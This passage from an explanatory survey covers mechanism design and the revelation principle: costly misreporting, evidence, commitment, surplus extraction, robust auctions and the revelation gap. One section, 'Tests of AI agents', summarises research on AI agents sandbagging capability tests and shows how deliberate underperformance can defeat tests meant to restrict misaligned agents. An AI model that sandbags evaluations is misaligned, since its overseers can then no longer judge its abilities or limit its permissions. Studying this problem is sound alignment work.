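This condition is the triangle inequality from geometry, with going directly from t to x costing no more than going through r. Suppose that in the original mechanism type r gets its outcome by passing for x. Another type t could get the same outcome by passing for x at cost c(x, t), but did not find that worthwhile. In the honest version, r no longer bears the cost c(x, r), so the designer can charge r a fee of that amount. To get r's outcome, t must now bear the cost c(r, t) of passing for r and also pay the fee. If the inequality holds, these add up to at least c(x, t), so t still does not find it worthwhile.

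In the produce example the inequality fails, because making a rotten crate look fresh costs 30, while the two smaller steps cost 10 each. Payments can still induce honesty if no chain of affordable lies leads from r back to t. The designer can then pay t to be honest without tempting r to imitate t, as with type 1 in the Green–Laffont example.

If payments cannot change, the condition is much stricter. Whenever r can pass for x, every other type must find it at least as easy to pass for x as for r. This is rarely true when lies take effort, because a bigger lie usually takes more effort than a smaller one.

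A designer can also restore honesty by asking the same question many times. Deneckere and Severinov (2000), in *Mechanism Design and Communication Costs*, point out that this works if every lie lowers the speaker's payoff and telling the truth does not. If each lie lowers the payoff by 10 and deceiving the designer would raise it by 20, requiring three separate statements is enough to deter lying. Each false statement must lower the payoff separately, so repetition might work for someone who finds lying stressful, but not where one coat of dye would deceive every inspector.

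### Finding the best rule

When honest rules are enough, the designer only has to decide which outcome each type should get. Otherwise, the designer also has to decide which false report each type should make, and these choices affect one another. Zhang and colleagues prove that finding the best rule is then NP-hard, which means that a fast general method for finding it would also give fast methods for many other problems that have no known fast method. This holds even with one participant, two possible outcomes and every type preferring the same outcome.

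Kephart describes an earlier proof, by Vincenzo Auletta and colleagues, that shows where the difficulty comes from by translating a logic puzzle into a mechanism. The puzzle is to determine whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause in a list, where a clause is a condition such as "A is true or B is false". In the mechanism, certain reports stand for statements like "A is true", and the designer attaches the outcome "true" or "false" to each one. Some participants must be able to get the outcome "true" by reporting one of the statements in their clause. Others must be able to get "false" by reporting either "A is true" or "A is false", so the designer cannot mark both as true. Finding outcomes that suit every participant therefore amounts to solving the puzzle.

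Kephart proves that even checking whether honesty is sufficient for one particular goal is hard in general. But if the nested range condition holds and everyone ranks the outcomes in the same way, Zhang and colleagues have a fast method for finding the best rule. An honest rule then only has to give anyone who can pass for another type an outcome at least as good as that type's. Their method turns this into the standard problem of finding the minimum cut that splits a network in two. If people rank outcomes differently, finding the best rule that doesn't involve chance can be hard even when honesty is sufficient.

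### Asking for everything a person can show

Green and Laffont let each person send just one message. Deneckere and Severinov drop this restriction and ask people to send every message they can. In the Green–Laffont example, type 1 sends "1" and "2", type 2 sends "2" and "3", and type 3 sends only "3". Type 1 can no longer pass for type 2, because it cannot send "3". If type t can send every message that type r can, the designer has to make sure that t does not prefer r's outcome. No such condition is needed for other pairs of types. If a suitably bad outcome is available for incomplete or invalid sets of messages, no other mechanism can achieve more.

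Some people may also be less able to lie than others. In the phone company example, the company had to sell heavy users the large plan for $26 instead of the full $30 to keep them from buying the small plan for $10. If half of heavy users cannot bring themselves to lie, the company could ask customers which kind of user they are and offer the large plan for $30 to those who say "heavy". Those who say "light" could choose between the small plan for $10 and the large one for $26. Honest heavy users would pay $30, while the others would say "light" and buy the large plan for $26. Revenue would rise from $18 to $19 per customer.

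Deneckere and Severinov call this a *password mechanism*, because the answer gives access to a particular menu. If the company insisted on a single honest answer from everyone, it could charge heavy users no more than $26, because those willing to lie would otherwise say "light". The scheme makes more money by charging honest people extra, which may be hard to defend. Deneckere and Severinov also suggest that privacy laws may sometimes do good by letting people report different incomes to a college and the tax office, because people who had to give both the same figure might understate their income for tax as well, but they offer no data on whether this happens.

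Economists call evidence *normal* if each type can present something that proves as much as all of its evidence together. With normal evidence, a version of the revelation principle holds, so the designer needs to consider only rules under which people truthfully report their types and show all their evidence. Evidence may not be normal when time is limited. For example, an applicant with five minutes in front of a committee may have to choose between two documents.

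### Strausz's repair

Strausz argues that the revelation principle never really failed, because Green and Laffont left something out of the outcome. In his version, a person first makes a claim about their type, which anyone can do. The mechanism then specifies both an outcome and the evidence that the person must show to get it. For the Green–Laffont example, the rule is:

| Claim | Outcome | Message the person must then send |
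|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | a | "1" |
| Type 2 | b | "3" |
| Type 3 | b | "3" |

Type 1 gains nothing by claiming to be type 2, because it would then have to send "3", which it cannot do. So everyone's first claim is honest. Strausz proves that this always works. He treats evidence that a person cannot produce as evidence they could produce, but only with a payoff so low that they would never choose to. The ordinary proof then applies. The auction in which bidders with values below 2/3 can bid above 1 also has an honest version, in which bidders state their values and those who want the discount must also bid above 1.

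The direct version of an income tax is a good precedent for this approach, because a person who reports a given ability also has to earn the corresponding income. *Score-based mechanisms* (2024) takes the same approach to costly misreporting. It applies Myerson's 1982 principle to a mechanism that recommends a score for each person to obtain and then makes a decision based on that score.

Kephart agrees that the principle holds "in a particular weak sense" but says that this is of little use to a designer. Type 2 still has to send the message "3", but the designer cannot learn this from the theorem and has to search for the right message for every type. With three types there are only four combinations to check, but with 40 types that can each send two messages there are more than a trillion. The main reason for using the revelation principle was to make this search easier, and the repaired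 version does not do so.

The disagreement is partly about words, since type 2 makes an honest claim and then sends a false message, and either one could count as the report. But Strausz also identifies a real difference in what designers can do. Suppose type 1 has documents A and C, type 2 has documents B and C, and the designer wants to give each type the outcome it likes less. A rule that only attaches an outcome to each document must attach one to C. Whichever outcome that is, one of the types prefers it and will show C. A designer who can demand A from anyone claiming to be type 1, and B from anyone claiming to be type 2, avoids this problem.

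A fine for showing C would also work, so the power to demand particular documents matters only when the designer has no punishment that everyone dislikes. Strausz notes that forcing people to present evidence may be too coercive in practice, and that many legal systems recognise a right to remain silent.

### When the designer need not make promises

In most mechanisms, the designer has to promise to do something it will later regret. For example, a seller with a minimum price must refuse to sell to a bidder who offers slightly less. When agents can present evidence, the designer can sometimes do just as well without such a promise.

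An example in Lipman's *Hotelling Lectures* (2023) shows both possibilities. It can be read as an employer setting the salary of a worker who wants to be paid as much as possible. The worker's ability is a whole number from 1 to 1,000, and 1,000 is twice as likely as any other level. Workers at every level below 1,000 can prove their ability, but those at 1,000 have no evidence.

Suppose first that the employer benefits only if the salary exactly matches the worker's ability. If the employer cannot make promises about pay, it pays 1,000 to anyone who shows no evidence, because 1,000 is the most likely ability. Nobody shows evidence, so the employer sets the right salary with probability 2/1001. If the employer could promise to pay nothing to people without evidence, everyone who had evidence would show it, and the employer would set the right salary with probability 999/1001.

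Now suppose the employer wants to minimise the average squared difference between salary and ability. Without a promise, it pays about 61.76 to anyone who shows nothing. This is the average ability of all silent workers, who include those with abilities up to 61 and those at 1,000. If the employer promised to pay silent workers less, more low-ability workers would reveal their abilities, but the large errors at 1,000 would grow. If it promised to pay them more, those errors would shrink, but more of the other workers would stay silent. The two effects balance at 61.76, the same salary the employer would pay without a promise.

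Promises also add nothing when one person faces a decision with only two possible outcomes, such as acceptance or rejection. *Mechanisms with Evidence* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2017) extends this kind of result to several participants. It assumes that types are independent, that evidence is normal, and that any two types of the same participant rank the outcomes either in the same order or in exactly opposite orders. Under these assumptions, an equilibrium without promises is as good for the designer as the best mechanism with them. The best mechanism also needs no randomness, and honesty can be each participant's best choice whatever the others report and show.

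One of their examples is a dean who has one job to give to one of several departments, all of which want it. As an illustration, suppose there are two departments, and the value to the dean of giving either one the job is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Department A can prove its value with probability 0.5, and department B with probability 0.8. A department with a low value will hide its evidence, so the dean has to estimate the value of a department that shows none. The consistent estimate is the number v that equals the average value among departments that have no evidence or have a value below v. This gives about 0.41 for A and 0.31 for B. The estimate is lower for B because B was more likely to have evidence.

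The best mechanism gives the job to A unless B proves a value above 0.41, in which case the job goes to whichever department proves the higher value. The dean does not have to promise to do this, because it is what the dean would want to do anyway, given what the departments choose to show. However, the theorem guarantees only that an equilibrium with this outcome exists, so the departments and the dean might still settle on a worse one.

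### Tests of AI agents

In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026), the participant is an AI agent whose goals and abilities the designer does not know. The agent can deliberately do badly on a test, which researchers call *sandbagging*, but it cannot pass a test that is beyond its abilities. Bergemann and colleagues assume that if agent A can pass every test that agent B can, and B can pass every test that agent C can, then A can pass every test that C can. This is the nested range condition again, so a revelation principle holds. The agent also acts after the tests, so Myerson's joint requirement of honesty and obedience applies.

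The results depend on how agents' ability relates to their goals. If more capable agents have goals closer to the designer's, the designer can give more freedom to agents that prove they are capable. Capable agents have no reason to hide their ability and less capable ones cannot fake it, so the designer does as well as if it knew each agent's type. If more capable agents have goals further from the designer's, the designer would like to restrict them more tightly, but they can avoid this by deliberately underperforming on the test, or sandbagging. The test then does not help, because the best the designer can do is give every agent the same permissions.

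*Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* adds that the usual formula for each type's expected gain needs a correction if agents can only understate their ability. In the earlier auctions, bidders could claim a value slightly above or slightly below their own, and ruling out both lies fixed what each type expected to gain. When agents cannot overstate their ability, one of those two constraints disappears.

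Bergemann and colleagues describe their assumption about tests as reasonable, and it suits certificates that people can withhold but not forge. It would fail if practice on similar questions could raise an agent's result slightly above its true level but no further. Like the university whose applicants take coaching, the designer might then have to set the pass mark above the ability level it wants.

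## How much must be known about the distribution of types?

The best bid in a first-price auction depends on how the bidders' values are distributed, even though the auction's rules do not. In the running example, each bidder bids half their value because the rival's value is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Suppose high values become more common, so that the chance of a value below v is F(v) = v² instead of v. If the rival bids two thirds of their value, a bid of b wins whenever the rival's value is below 3b/2, which has probability 9b²/4. A bidder with value v then expects to gain (v − b) × 9b²/4, which is largest at b = 2v/3. In equilibrium, both bidders therefore bid two thirds of their value.

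### Who needs the prior

The direct version of this auction does have to change. Suppose the seller still enters half of each reported value as a bid. A bidder with value 0.6 wants a bid of 0.4, and gets it by reporting 0.8. If the rival is honest, that report brings an expected gain of 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.128, compared with 0.3 × 0.36 = 0.108 for the truth. In equilibrium everyone reports 4v/3. (The seller has to accept reports above 1, because a bidder with value 0.9 reports 1.2.)

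The bidders' false reports cancel the seller's mistake, so the same bidder wins and pays the same price as in the first-price auction. But a seller who believed the reports would overestimate every value by a third. To make honest reporting an equilibrium again, the seller has to replace one half with two thirds, which requires knowing the new distribution.

| Rule | What the seller must know | What a bidder must know |
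|---|---|---|
| First-price auction | Nothing | The distribution of the rival's value |
| Direct version of the first-price auction | The distribution | That the seller has it right |
| Second-price auction | Nothing | Nothing |
| Second-price auction with the best minimum price | The distribution | Nothing |

The best minimum price is 0.5 for uniform values and about 0.58 when F(v) = v². A seller who doesn't know the distribution can leave it out, and the loss shrinks as more bidders take part. According to Hartline (2026), in *Robustness in Mechanism Design*, a survey of the field, a second-price auction with n similar bidders earns at least 1 − 1/n of the highest possible revenue, under a standard regularity condition. That is only half with two bidders, but 90% with ten. (In the running example the share is 80%, since the auction earns 1/3 and the optimum is 5/12.)

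### Betting on the rival's type

Knowing the prior helps a seller much more when the bidders' values are correlated. *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions* (Cremer and McLean, 1988) shows when a seller can earn as much as if it knew every bidder's value.

Suppose two bidders each value an item at 10 or 20. Both values are 10 with probability 0.4, both are 20 with probability 0.4, and each of the two mismatches has probability 0.1. A bidder therefore thinks the rival has the same value with probability 0.8. The higher of the two values is 16 on average. A second-price auction earns 14 on average, because a high bidder who meets a low one pays only 10. A high bidder meets a low one with probability 0.2 and so has an expected gain of 2, while a low bidder gains nothing.

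The seller now charges a fee of 2 to anyone who reports 20. Anyone who reports 10 must take a bet that pays 1/3 if the rival reports 10 and costs 4/3 if the rival reports 20. The bet is fair to an honest low bidder, because 0.8 × 1/3 equals 0.2 × 4/3. A high bidder would expect to lose money on it, because they think the rival is probably high too.

| Bidder who reports 10 | Chance that the rival is low | Gain from the auction | Gain from the bet | Total |
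|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value 10 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Value 20 | 0.2 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Value 10, with a different belief | 0.7 | 0 | −1/6 | −1/6 |

A high bidder gets 0 whether it lies or is honest, because the fee cancels the expected gain of 2. (Doubling the bet would make lying strictly worse.) A low bidder who reported 20 would lose 3. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, everyone is just willing to take part, and the seller earns the full 16. The bidders gain nothing from their private information, even though the seller doesn't have it when the auction starts.

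The last row of the table shows how much this depends on the prior. If a low bidder thinks the rival is low with probability 0.7 instead of 0.8, the bet costs them 1/6 on average, so they stay out. The seller then has no buyer when both values are low.

The method works because the two types have different beliefs about the rival. If the values were independent, a bet that was fair to a low bidder would also be fair to a high one. With more than two types, Cremer and McLean's condition, *convex independence*, is that no type's beliefs are a weighted average of other types' beliefs. Suppose a middle type's beliefs were halfway between those of two other types. Any bet that cost each of the others at least their gain from lying would cost the middle type at least the average of those gains. If that were more than the middle type expected to earn from the auction, it would stay out.

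Convex independence holds for almost every way of assigning beliefs to types, provided each type has a single, known belief and there are at least as many events to bet on as there are types. Lopomo, Rigotti and Shannon (2018), in *Uncertainty and Robustness of Surplus Extraction*, call this a puzzle for the theory because it suggests that private information usually has no value and that sellers should run complicated lotteries, and neither seems realistic. They note that the method may fail in practice because bidders may dislike risk, be unable to pay when they lose the bet, collude, or have other sellers to go to.

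*On the Generic (Im)Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction in Mechanism Design* (Heifetz and Neeman, 2006) questions whether the condition is so common. A seller can extract everything only if a bidder's beliefs about the rival reveal the bidder's own value. If a bidder with value 10 and a bidder with value 20 could have read the same market report and drawn the same conclusion about the rival, no bet would tell them apart. Heifetz and Neeman show that once a seller allows for one prior under which this can happen, and for mixtures of it with other priors, full extraction becomes the exception. Later authors replied that the answer depends on how one measures "almost every" prior.

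### Robust mechanism design

In 1987 the economist Robert Wilson called on game theorists to weaken their assumptions about what everyone commonly knows. Following him, Bergemann and Morris (2005) complain in *Robust Mechanism Design* that the literature "assumes too much common knowledge of the environment", and ask what a planner can achieve if participants might have any beliefs about one another.

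When each person cares only about their own type, a rule that is truthful for every possible belief must satisfy the dominant-strategy constraint from the first section. Such a rule must be truthful even for someone who is certain what the rival will report, and for that person the average in the Bayesian constraint covers only one report. Since that could be any report, honesty has to be best against each of them. The direct version of the first-price auction doesn't meet this standard, because honesty there is best only on average.

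Bergemann and Morris identify settings in which a rule that works for every possible belief must also meet the demanding standard of being truthful case by case, such as when there is exactly one right outcome for each combination of types. This is not true in all settings. For example, they find that a rule requiring payments to balance can sometimes work for every possible belief without meeting that standard.

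In the correlated example, the best dominant-strategy auction earns the seller 15. It is a second-price auction, except that a high bidder pays 15 against a low rival. This leaves the high bidder a gain of 5, the same as from posing as low and getting half a chance of buying at 10. Under dominant strategies, the seller could recover the missing 1 only by refusing to sell when both bidders are low, which would cost 4. Bets can therefore earn at most 1 more for a seller who knows the prior exactly, and they risk driving away low bidders if the seller's prior is slightly wrong.

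Lopomo and colleagues study an intermediate case, in which the seller knows only that each type's belief lies within some range. Suppose a low bidder thinks the rival is low with a probability between 0.7 and 0.9, while a high bidder thinks so with a probability between 0.1 and 0.3. Let the winner pay their own report, and let anyone who reports 10 take a bet that pays 1.125 if the rival is low and costs 2.625 if the rival is high. The most pessimistic low bidder just breaks even. A high bidder who posed as low would gain at most 1.5 in the auction and lose at least 1.5 on the bet. If the true probability of a match is still 0.8, the seller earns 15.625, losing only 0.375 because most low bidders now have a slightly favourable bet.

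This works only if the two ranges are far enough apart. If a low bidder's belief could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.9 and a high bidder's anywhere from 0.1 to 0.6, both might think the rival is equally likely to be low or high. Any bet that a low bidder with this belief accepts would then not deter a high bidder who shares it. Lopomo and colleagues show that when types share a rich enough set of possible beliefs, the seller may have to offer everyone the same contract.

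### Priors that differ slightly

Plenty of past data may not solve the problem. If the seller and bidders have all studied the same auctions, their priors should be close, even if not identical, but *Auction Design with Heterogeneous Priors* (Pham and Yamashita, 2023) shows that this closeness may not help at all.

In their example, two bidders value an item at 1 or 2. Each matching pair has probability 1/3 and each mismatch 1/6. If everyone shares this prior, an auction with side-bets earns the full surplus of 5/3. Now suppose that both bidders start from a slightly different prior, which moves some of the values down by a tiny amount ε:

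| Pair of values under the seller's prior | Pair under the bidders' prior | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1 − ε and 1 − ε | 1/3 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 and 2 − ε | 1/6 |
| 2 and 1 | 2 − ε and 1 | 1/6 |
| 2 and 2 | 2 and 2 | 1/3 |

No value has moved by more than ε, so the two priors are almost the same by the usual measure. But under the bidders' prior, each value appears in only one kind of pair. A bidder with value 1 is now certain that the rival's value is 2 − ε, expects to be outbid, and stays out. A bidder with value 2 is certain that the rival's value is also 2, and stays out as well. If the seller's prior is the true one, only the values 1 and 2 occur, so nobody takes part and revenue falls from 5/3 to zero, however small ε is.

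Pham and Yamashita prove that the problem extends beyond this auction. If the seller knows only that everyone's priors are within some distance of its own, then under a mild condition on the seller's prior, the most revenue it can guarantee is what the best dominant-strategy auction earns, which is 3/2 in the example. Kim-Sau Chung and Jeffrey Ely had already reached the same conclusion for a seller who knows very little about what bidders believe.

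This result is compatible with Lopomo and colleagues' apparently opposite one because the two papers limit different things. Lopomo and colleagues limit what a bidder may believe about the rival after learning their own value, and small uncertainty about those beliefs does little harm. Pham and Yamashita limit the prior that bidders start from, and a tiny change in a prior can turn a vague belief about the rival into certainty. Data on past values are better evidence about the prior than about what a bidder infers from a particular value. Still, Pham and Yamashita's bidders have very contrived beliefs, and a seller who could rule those out might safely do better.

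### Profiting from mistaken beliefs

A seller who knows exactly how bidders' beliefs are wrong can exploit the error. Lu and Zhang (2026), in *Payment Design under Belief Disagreement*, consider bidders who overestimate how much others resemble them, a bias called *taste projection*. The seller has to leave high bidders some gain to keep them honest, but can choose the events in which they receive it. The seller does best to pay in the event whose probability bidders overestimate, because they value the promise at more than the seller expects to pay.

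Suppose two bidders' values are 10 or 20, independent and equally likely, but each bidder thinks the rival shares their value with probability 0.8. With correct beliefs, the best dominant-strategy auction would charge a high bidder 15 against a low rival and 20 against a high one, and earn 15 on average. With the mistaken beliefs, the seller can charge 20 against a low rival and 17.5 against a high one. A high bidder then expects to gain 1 from reporting honestly (0.8 × 1/2 × 2.5) and 1 from posing as low (0.2 × 1/2 × 10), so honesty is still a best choice. The rival is actually high only half the time, so the high bidder's true average gain is 0.625. Average revenue rises to 16.875, out of a possible 17.5.

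Lu and Zhang require that this scheme, unlike the bets of Cremer and McLean, never make an honest bidder pay more than the item is worth to them. But they find that its revenue advantage over a second-price auction can disappear when bidders have to choose from a short list of price bands. Using 1,000 eBay auctions of collectible coin sets to set realistic values, they calculate that with four buyers and ten bands such a rule would earn $20.91, compared with $16.84 for a second-price auction. With only two bands, it would earn $3.80 less than the second-price auction. The eBay data don't show whether real bidders have the bias. Under a different model of the mistaken beliefs, an ordinary first-price auction did better than every honest rule with the same ten bands.

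Bidders' mistaken beliefs can also raise revenue without any effort by the seller. In an example from *Mechanism Design with Information Leakage* (2025), each of two bidders in a first-price auction wrongly believes that the other will see their bid before responding. They can't both be right, so no common prior could produce these beliefs. Each bids more to discourage the imagined response. With the paper's value distribution, a bidder with value 1.5 raises their bid from about 0.83 to 0.88, and the seller earns more than the maximum in Myerson's theory of optimal auctions. If one bidder could actually see the other's bid, and both knew how likely this was, the seller would lose more from the leak than it gained from the higher bids.

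Without a common prior, it is also unclear what a designer should maximise. Suppose one person thinks the chance of rain tomorrow is 80% and another thinks it is 20%. If they bet $10 at even odds, each expects to gain $6. Their expected gains add up to $12, but the bet only moves $10 from one person to the other. *Opening the Strategic Pandora Box* (2026) therefore proposes a performance measure that excludes gains from such bets.

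### When only the participants know the prior

A designer may know less about the distribution of types than the participants do. An online marketplace, for example, applies the same rules to millions of items, while the traders in each item know its market. The designer then can't construct a truthful direct mechanism in the usual way, because the designer can't work out what people would have done.

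Whitmeyer illustrates this with a dictator. In a business version of the example, a head office has to put machine A or machine B in a factory. The operator knows which machine suits the site but always prefers A. The manager wants the machine that suits the site and doesn't know which one it is, but knows how often each machine suits sites in the region. A suits 80% of sites in some regions and 20% in others. The head office also wants the machine that suits the site, but doesn't know which kind of region this is.

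If head office lets the manager choose, the manager picks whichever machine is usually right in the region, and is correct 80% of the time in both kinds of region. A truthful direct mechanism can't match this. Both types of operator want A, so if one report made A more likely, everyone would give that report. The operator's report therefore can't affect the choice, and the manager has no type to report, so the mechanism must choose A with the same fixed probability in both kinds of region. Always choosing A is right 80% of the time in one kind and 20% in the other, and tossing a coin is right half the time in both. A head office that assumed A was usually right in the region would see no loss from using the direct mechanism.

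In this example, a mechanism that is truthful in one region is also truthful in the other. More often, changing the prior also changes people's incentives, as it did for the seller who halved the bids. The exception is a set of priors with *common interim beliefs*, meaning that every prior in the set gives each type the same beliefs about the other participants. This condition doesn't apply to anyone with only one possible type, like the manager. Whitmeyer proves that without common interim beliefs, there are always situations in which some indirect mechanism does better than every truthful direct one. This holds even if the designer makes the most optimistic assumptions about the prior and about which equilibrium people will play.

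The condition of common interim beliefs is extremely restrictive, because once two participants have private information, it holds only if the designer already knows the prior. Let p and q be two possible priors that give positive probability to every combination of types. If type t of the first person has the same beliefs about the second person under both priors, then the ratio p(t, t′)/q(t, t′) is the same for every t′. By the same argument for the second person, the ratio is also the same for every t, so it is constant. Since the probabilities under each prior add up to 1, the constant is 1 and the priors are identical.

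### The revelation gap

A designer who must choose one mechanism for many possible priors needs a way to compare performance across them. Suppose a seller knows only that a single buyer's value is between 1 and 100. Posting a price of 1 guarantees revenue of 1, but if the buyer's value is 100, this is only 1% of what the seller could have earned. A suitable random price guarantees average revenue of about 18% of the buyer's value, whatever that value is. Another random price limits the average shortfall to about 37, but earns nothing from buyers with values below 37.

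Hartline argues for guaranteeing a share, because it means the same thing for cheap and expensive items. The benchmark is the *second best*, which is what the best mechanism would achieve if the designer knew the prior but still had to respect incentives and participation. A mechanism's guarantee is the smallest share of the second best that it achieves under any prior the designer considers possible. Feng and Hartline (2018), in *An End-to-end Argument in Mechanism Design (Prior-independent Auctions for Budgeted Agents)*, then define the *revelation gap*, the share of the best possible guarantee that a designer loses by allowing only truthful direct mechanisms. As Hartline now writes it, the gap is

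1 − (best guarantee from truthful direct mechanisms) / (best guarantee from all mechanisms).

A mechanism is "truthful" here if people report only their types and honesty is an equilibrium under every prior in the set. A gap of 0 means that the best truthful mechanism guarantees as much as the best mechanism of any kind, and a gap of 1 means that truthful mechanisms guarantee nothing while others guarantee something.

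Trade between one buyer and one seller has a gap of 1. In the non-truthful mechanism that does well, a coin toss decides which of the two names a price, and the other accepts or refuses. Whoever names the price uses what they know about the other side, so the designer doesn't need to know the distribution of types.

This *random proposer* mechanism always achieves at least half of the second best. With independent values, no mechanism is better for the proposer than naming a price, so the proposer gains at least as much as in the second-best mechanism. The total gain is therefore at least the buyer's second-best gain when the buyer proposes, and at least the seller's when the seller proposes. Each proposes half the time, so the average total gain is at least half the sum of their second-best gains.

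Random proposer often achieves much more than half of the second best, but half is the most it can guarantee. If both values are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, a buyer with value v offers v/2, and the average gain from trade is 1/8, whoever proposes. This is 89% of the second-best figure of 9/64 given earlier. Now suppose the buyer's value is 1 and the seller's cost is distributed so that an offer of b is accepted with probability 0.01/(1 − b), for offers up to 0.99. Every such offer gives the buyer an expected gain of 0.01, so the buyer may as well offer 0, and trade rarely happens. A seller who proposes asks for 1 and always trades. Random proposer then achieves 59% of the second best, and the share approaches one half with more extreme cost distributions.

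Truthful mechanisms fail because the set of priors includes ones under which each side knows the other's value. By the argument of Bergemann and Morris, honesty must then be a dominant strategy. For every pair of values, neither side may lose by taking part, and the mechanism may not run a deficit. Suppose such a mechanism guaranteed that any worthwhile trade happened with probability at least k, and that the probability was exactly k when the buyer's value was v and the seller's was c. The buyer could claim a value just above c, still trade with probability at least k, and pay no more than about c when trading. An honest buyer must therefore gain at least k(v − c), and by the same reasoning so must an honest seller. Their gains must total at least 2k(v − c), but the trade creates only k(v − c), so k must be zero.

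A fixed price can prevent a trade that would benefit both sides. For example, a price of 0.5 prevents trade between a seller with cost 0.3 and a buyer with value 0.4. A price drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1 sometimes allows this trade, but if the cost were 0.30 and the value 0.31, it would allow trade only 1% of the time.

Truthful mechanisms may do better in practice than this result suggests. With uniform values, a fixed price of 0.5 produces average gains from trade of 1/8, the same as random proposer. Hartline cites a theorem by Preston McAfee that if the seller's median cost is no higher than the buyer's median value, any price between the two medians achieves at least half of the possible gains from trade. A designer who knows roughly where the medians are can therefore use a truthful mechanism with a reasonable guarantee. The gap between truthful and non-truthful mechanisms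 is total only when the designer has to cover every possible pair of values with one rule.

Other known gaps are smaller. Feng and Hartline study an auction in which all bidders have the same limited budget and the designer wants the item to go to someone who values it highly. In an *all-pay* auction, everyone pays their bid whether they win or not. Bidders whose values are above a threshold all bid their whole budget and have an equal chance of winning. The best threshold depends on the prior, but the bidders arrive at it themselves in equilibrium, so the all-pay auction achieves the full second best for every suitably regular distribution. For truthful mechanisms, Feng and Hartline proved only that the best guarantee is between 37% and about 99% of the second best, so the gap might be as small as 1%.

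### Pricing from one sample

Feng, Hartline and Li (2021), in *Revelation Gap for Pricing from Samples*, ask how a seller can best use a single piece of evidence about the market, such as the price one earlier buyer was willing to pay. The seller sees one value, s, drawn from the same distribution as the buyer's value. The buyer knows the distribution but not s.

A truthful mechanism can only use the sample to set a price, which may be partly random. The simplest rule is to charge the sample value, s. If values are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, this earns 1/6 on average, or 67% of the optimal 1/4. Alternatively, the seller can ask the buyer to commit to paying 0.824 × s before learning s. In the uniform case, the buyer expects s to be 0.5 on average, so they expect to pay 0.412 and accept if their value is at least that much. They accept with probability 0.588, so the seller earns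 0.588 × 0.412 ≈ 0.242 on average, or 97% of the optimum.

The buyer's decision reflects the average of the distribution, which the seller doesn't know. For distributions without heavy tails (those with a *monotone hazard rate*), Hartline reports that this rule guarantees at least 77% of the optimal revenue, while the best truthful rule guarantees about 65%. No mechanism, truthful or not, can guarantee more than 93%, so the revelation gap is between 16% and 31%.

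The rule exposes buyers to a risk that a posted price would spare them. Someone with a value of 0.5 who accepts gains on average but may have to pay as much as 0.82. Feng and colleagues also acknowledge that their mechanism relies on the buyer knowing the prior, a disadvantage compared with truthful mechanisms, which require nobody to know it.

### Could the designer simply ask?

If the participants know the prior, the designer could ask them for it. In the factory example, the manager would gladly tell head office which machine is usually right. Whitmeyer shows that if people may report the prior as well as their type, direct mechanisms are again as good as any others, provided the participants play the equilibrium the designer prefers. In this sense, the revelation gap comes from a narrow definition of what people may report, not from any special power of actions.

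With several participants, a designer can check their answers about the distribution against each other. Suppose a seller asks all the bidders for the distribution of values, runs the auction that is best for that distribution if they agree, and cancels the sale if they don't. Nobody gains by being the only one to lie about the distribution. The bidders might still agree on a false answer that leads to a low minimum price, but researchers in *implementation theory* have designed more elaborate schemes that avoid this. Some of these achieve the second best, or come as close to it as one likes, even if the designer knows nothing about the distribution.

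Hartline regards these successes as "negative results for the model". Feng and Hartline had earlier called the mechanisms "fragile and impractical" and said that they rely on too literal a reading of equilibrium. Pham and Yamashita's example illustrates the objection. If one bidder thinks 25% of values are below 0.5 and another thinks 26%, a seller who cancels the sale whenever the answers differ will never sell anything.

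But a revelation gap that depends on ruling out such schemes is only as convincing as the reasons for ruling them out. Hartline's examples mostly avoid this problem. In trade between two people, truthful mechanisms guarantee nothing, so any positive guarantee produces a gap of 1. With common budgets, the all-pay auction already achieves the second best, so asking for the prior could not improve on it. With a single buyer, the seller cannot check the buyer's answer against anyone else's.

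A seller can also try to learn the distribution from what earlier customers did. *Stable Mechanisms* argues that such learning makes worst-case guarantees less compelling, because a mechanism's own sales data may soon rule out the distribution that the designer was guarding against. But the data may be too limited for the seller to find the best rule. Suppose 60% of buyers would pay up to $10 and the rest would pay up to $30. A seller who charges $10 sells to everyone and earns $10 per buyer. Charging $9 would earn less, and so would charging $11, which only 40% of buyers would pay. A price of $30 would earn $12 per buyer, but the seller cannot learn this from sales at $10. In the paper's model, a posted price can persist whenever small changes to it would reduce revenue, even if a very different price would be better.

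## What else must hold for actions and truthful reports to be equivalent?

Even if the designer knows the prior and every type can take every action, the revelation principle only matches an equilibrium of the original mechanism with an equilibrium of a direct mechanism. Either mechanism may have other equilibria. The proof also assumes that the designer keeps to its rule after reading the reports, and that a full report takes no resources to send or process. When one of these assumptions fails, a mechanism that uses actions may achieve something that truthful reports cannot.

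### Equilibria the designer did not want

In the running example, the seller earns an average of 1/3 from the second-price auction when both bidders report honestly. But the auction also has an equilibrium in which the first bidder always reports 1 and the second always reports 0, so the first bidder wins and pays nothing. The second could win only by reporting at least 1, and would then pay 1 for an item worth less, so neither bidder gains by changing their report. The first-price auction has no such equilibrium, because in its only equilibrium both bidders bid half their value. A seller who switched from the first-price to the second-price auction would expect the same revenue from honest bidders, but would make collusion easier.

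Whitmeyer uses a small game to show that sometimes no direct mechanism can avoid this problem. The game can be read as a manager asking two employees whether their projects are on schedule. Each employee knows only about their own project, which is on schedule with probability one half. Neither minds lying in itself, but each gets −1 if only one of them lies, and 0 if both lie or both tell the truth. The manager gets 10 if both tell the truth, 4 if both lie and 1 if only one lies.

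Telling the truth together and lying together are both equilibria. There is also an equilibrium in which each employee tells the truth half the time. The manager then gets 10 a quarter of the time, 4 a quarter of the time and 1 otherwise, which averages 4.

Now suppose the manager allows a third answer, C, which works like an accusation that the other employee is lying. Each employee's payoffs are then:

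| Employee's answer | Other tells the truth | Other lies | Other answers C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Lie | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| C | −1/2 | 1 | −1/2 |

Answering C is better than lying whatever the other employee does, so nobody lies. Once neither expects the other to lie, telling the truth is better than answering C. In the only equilibrium, both tell the truth, and the manager gets 10 even though nobody uses the extra answer.

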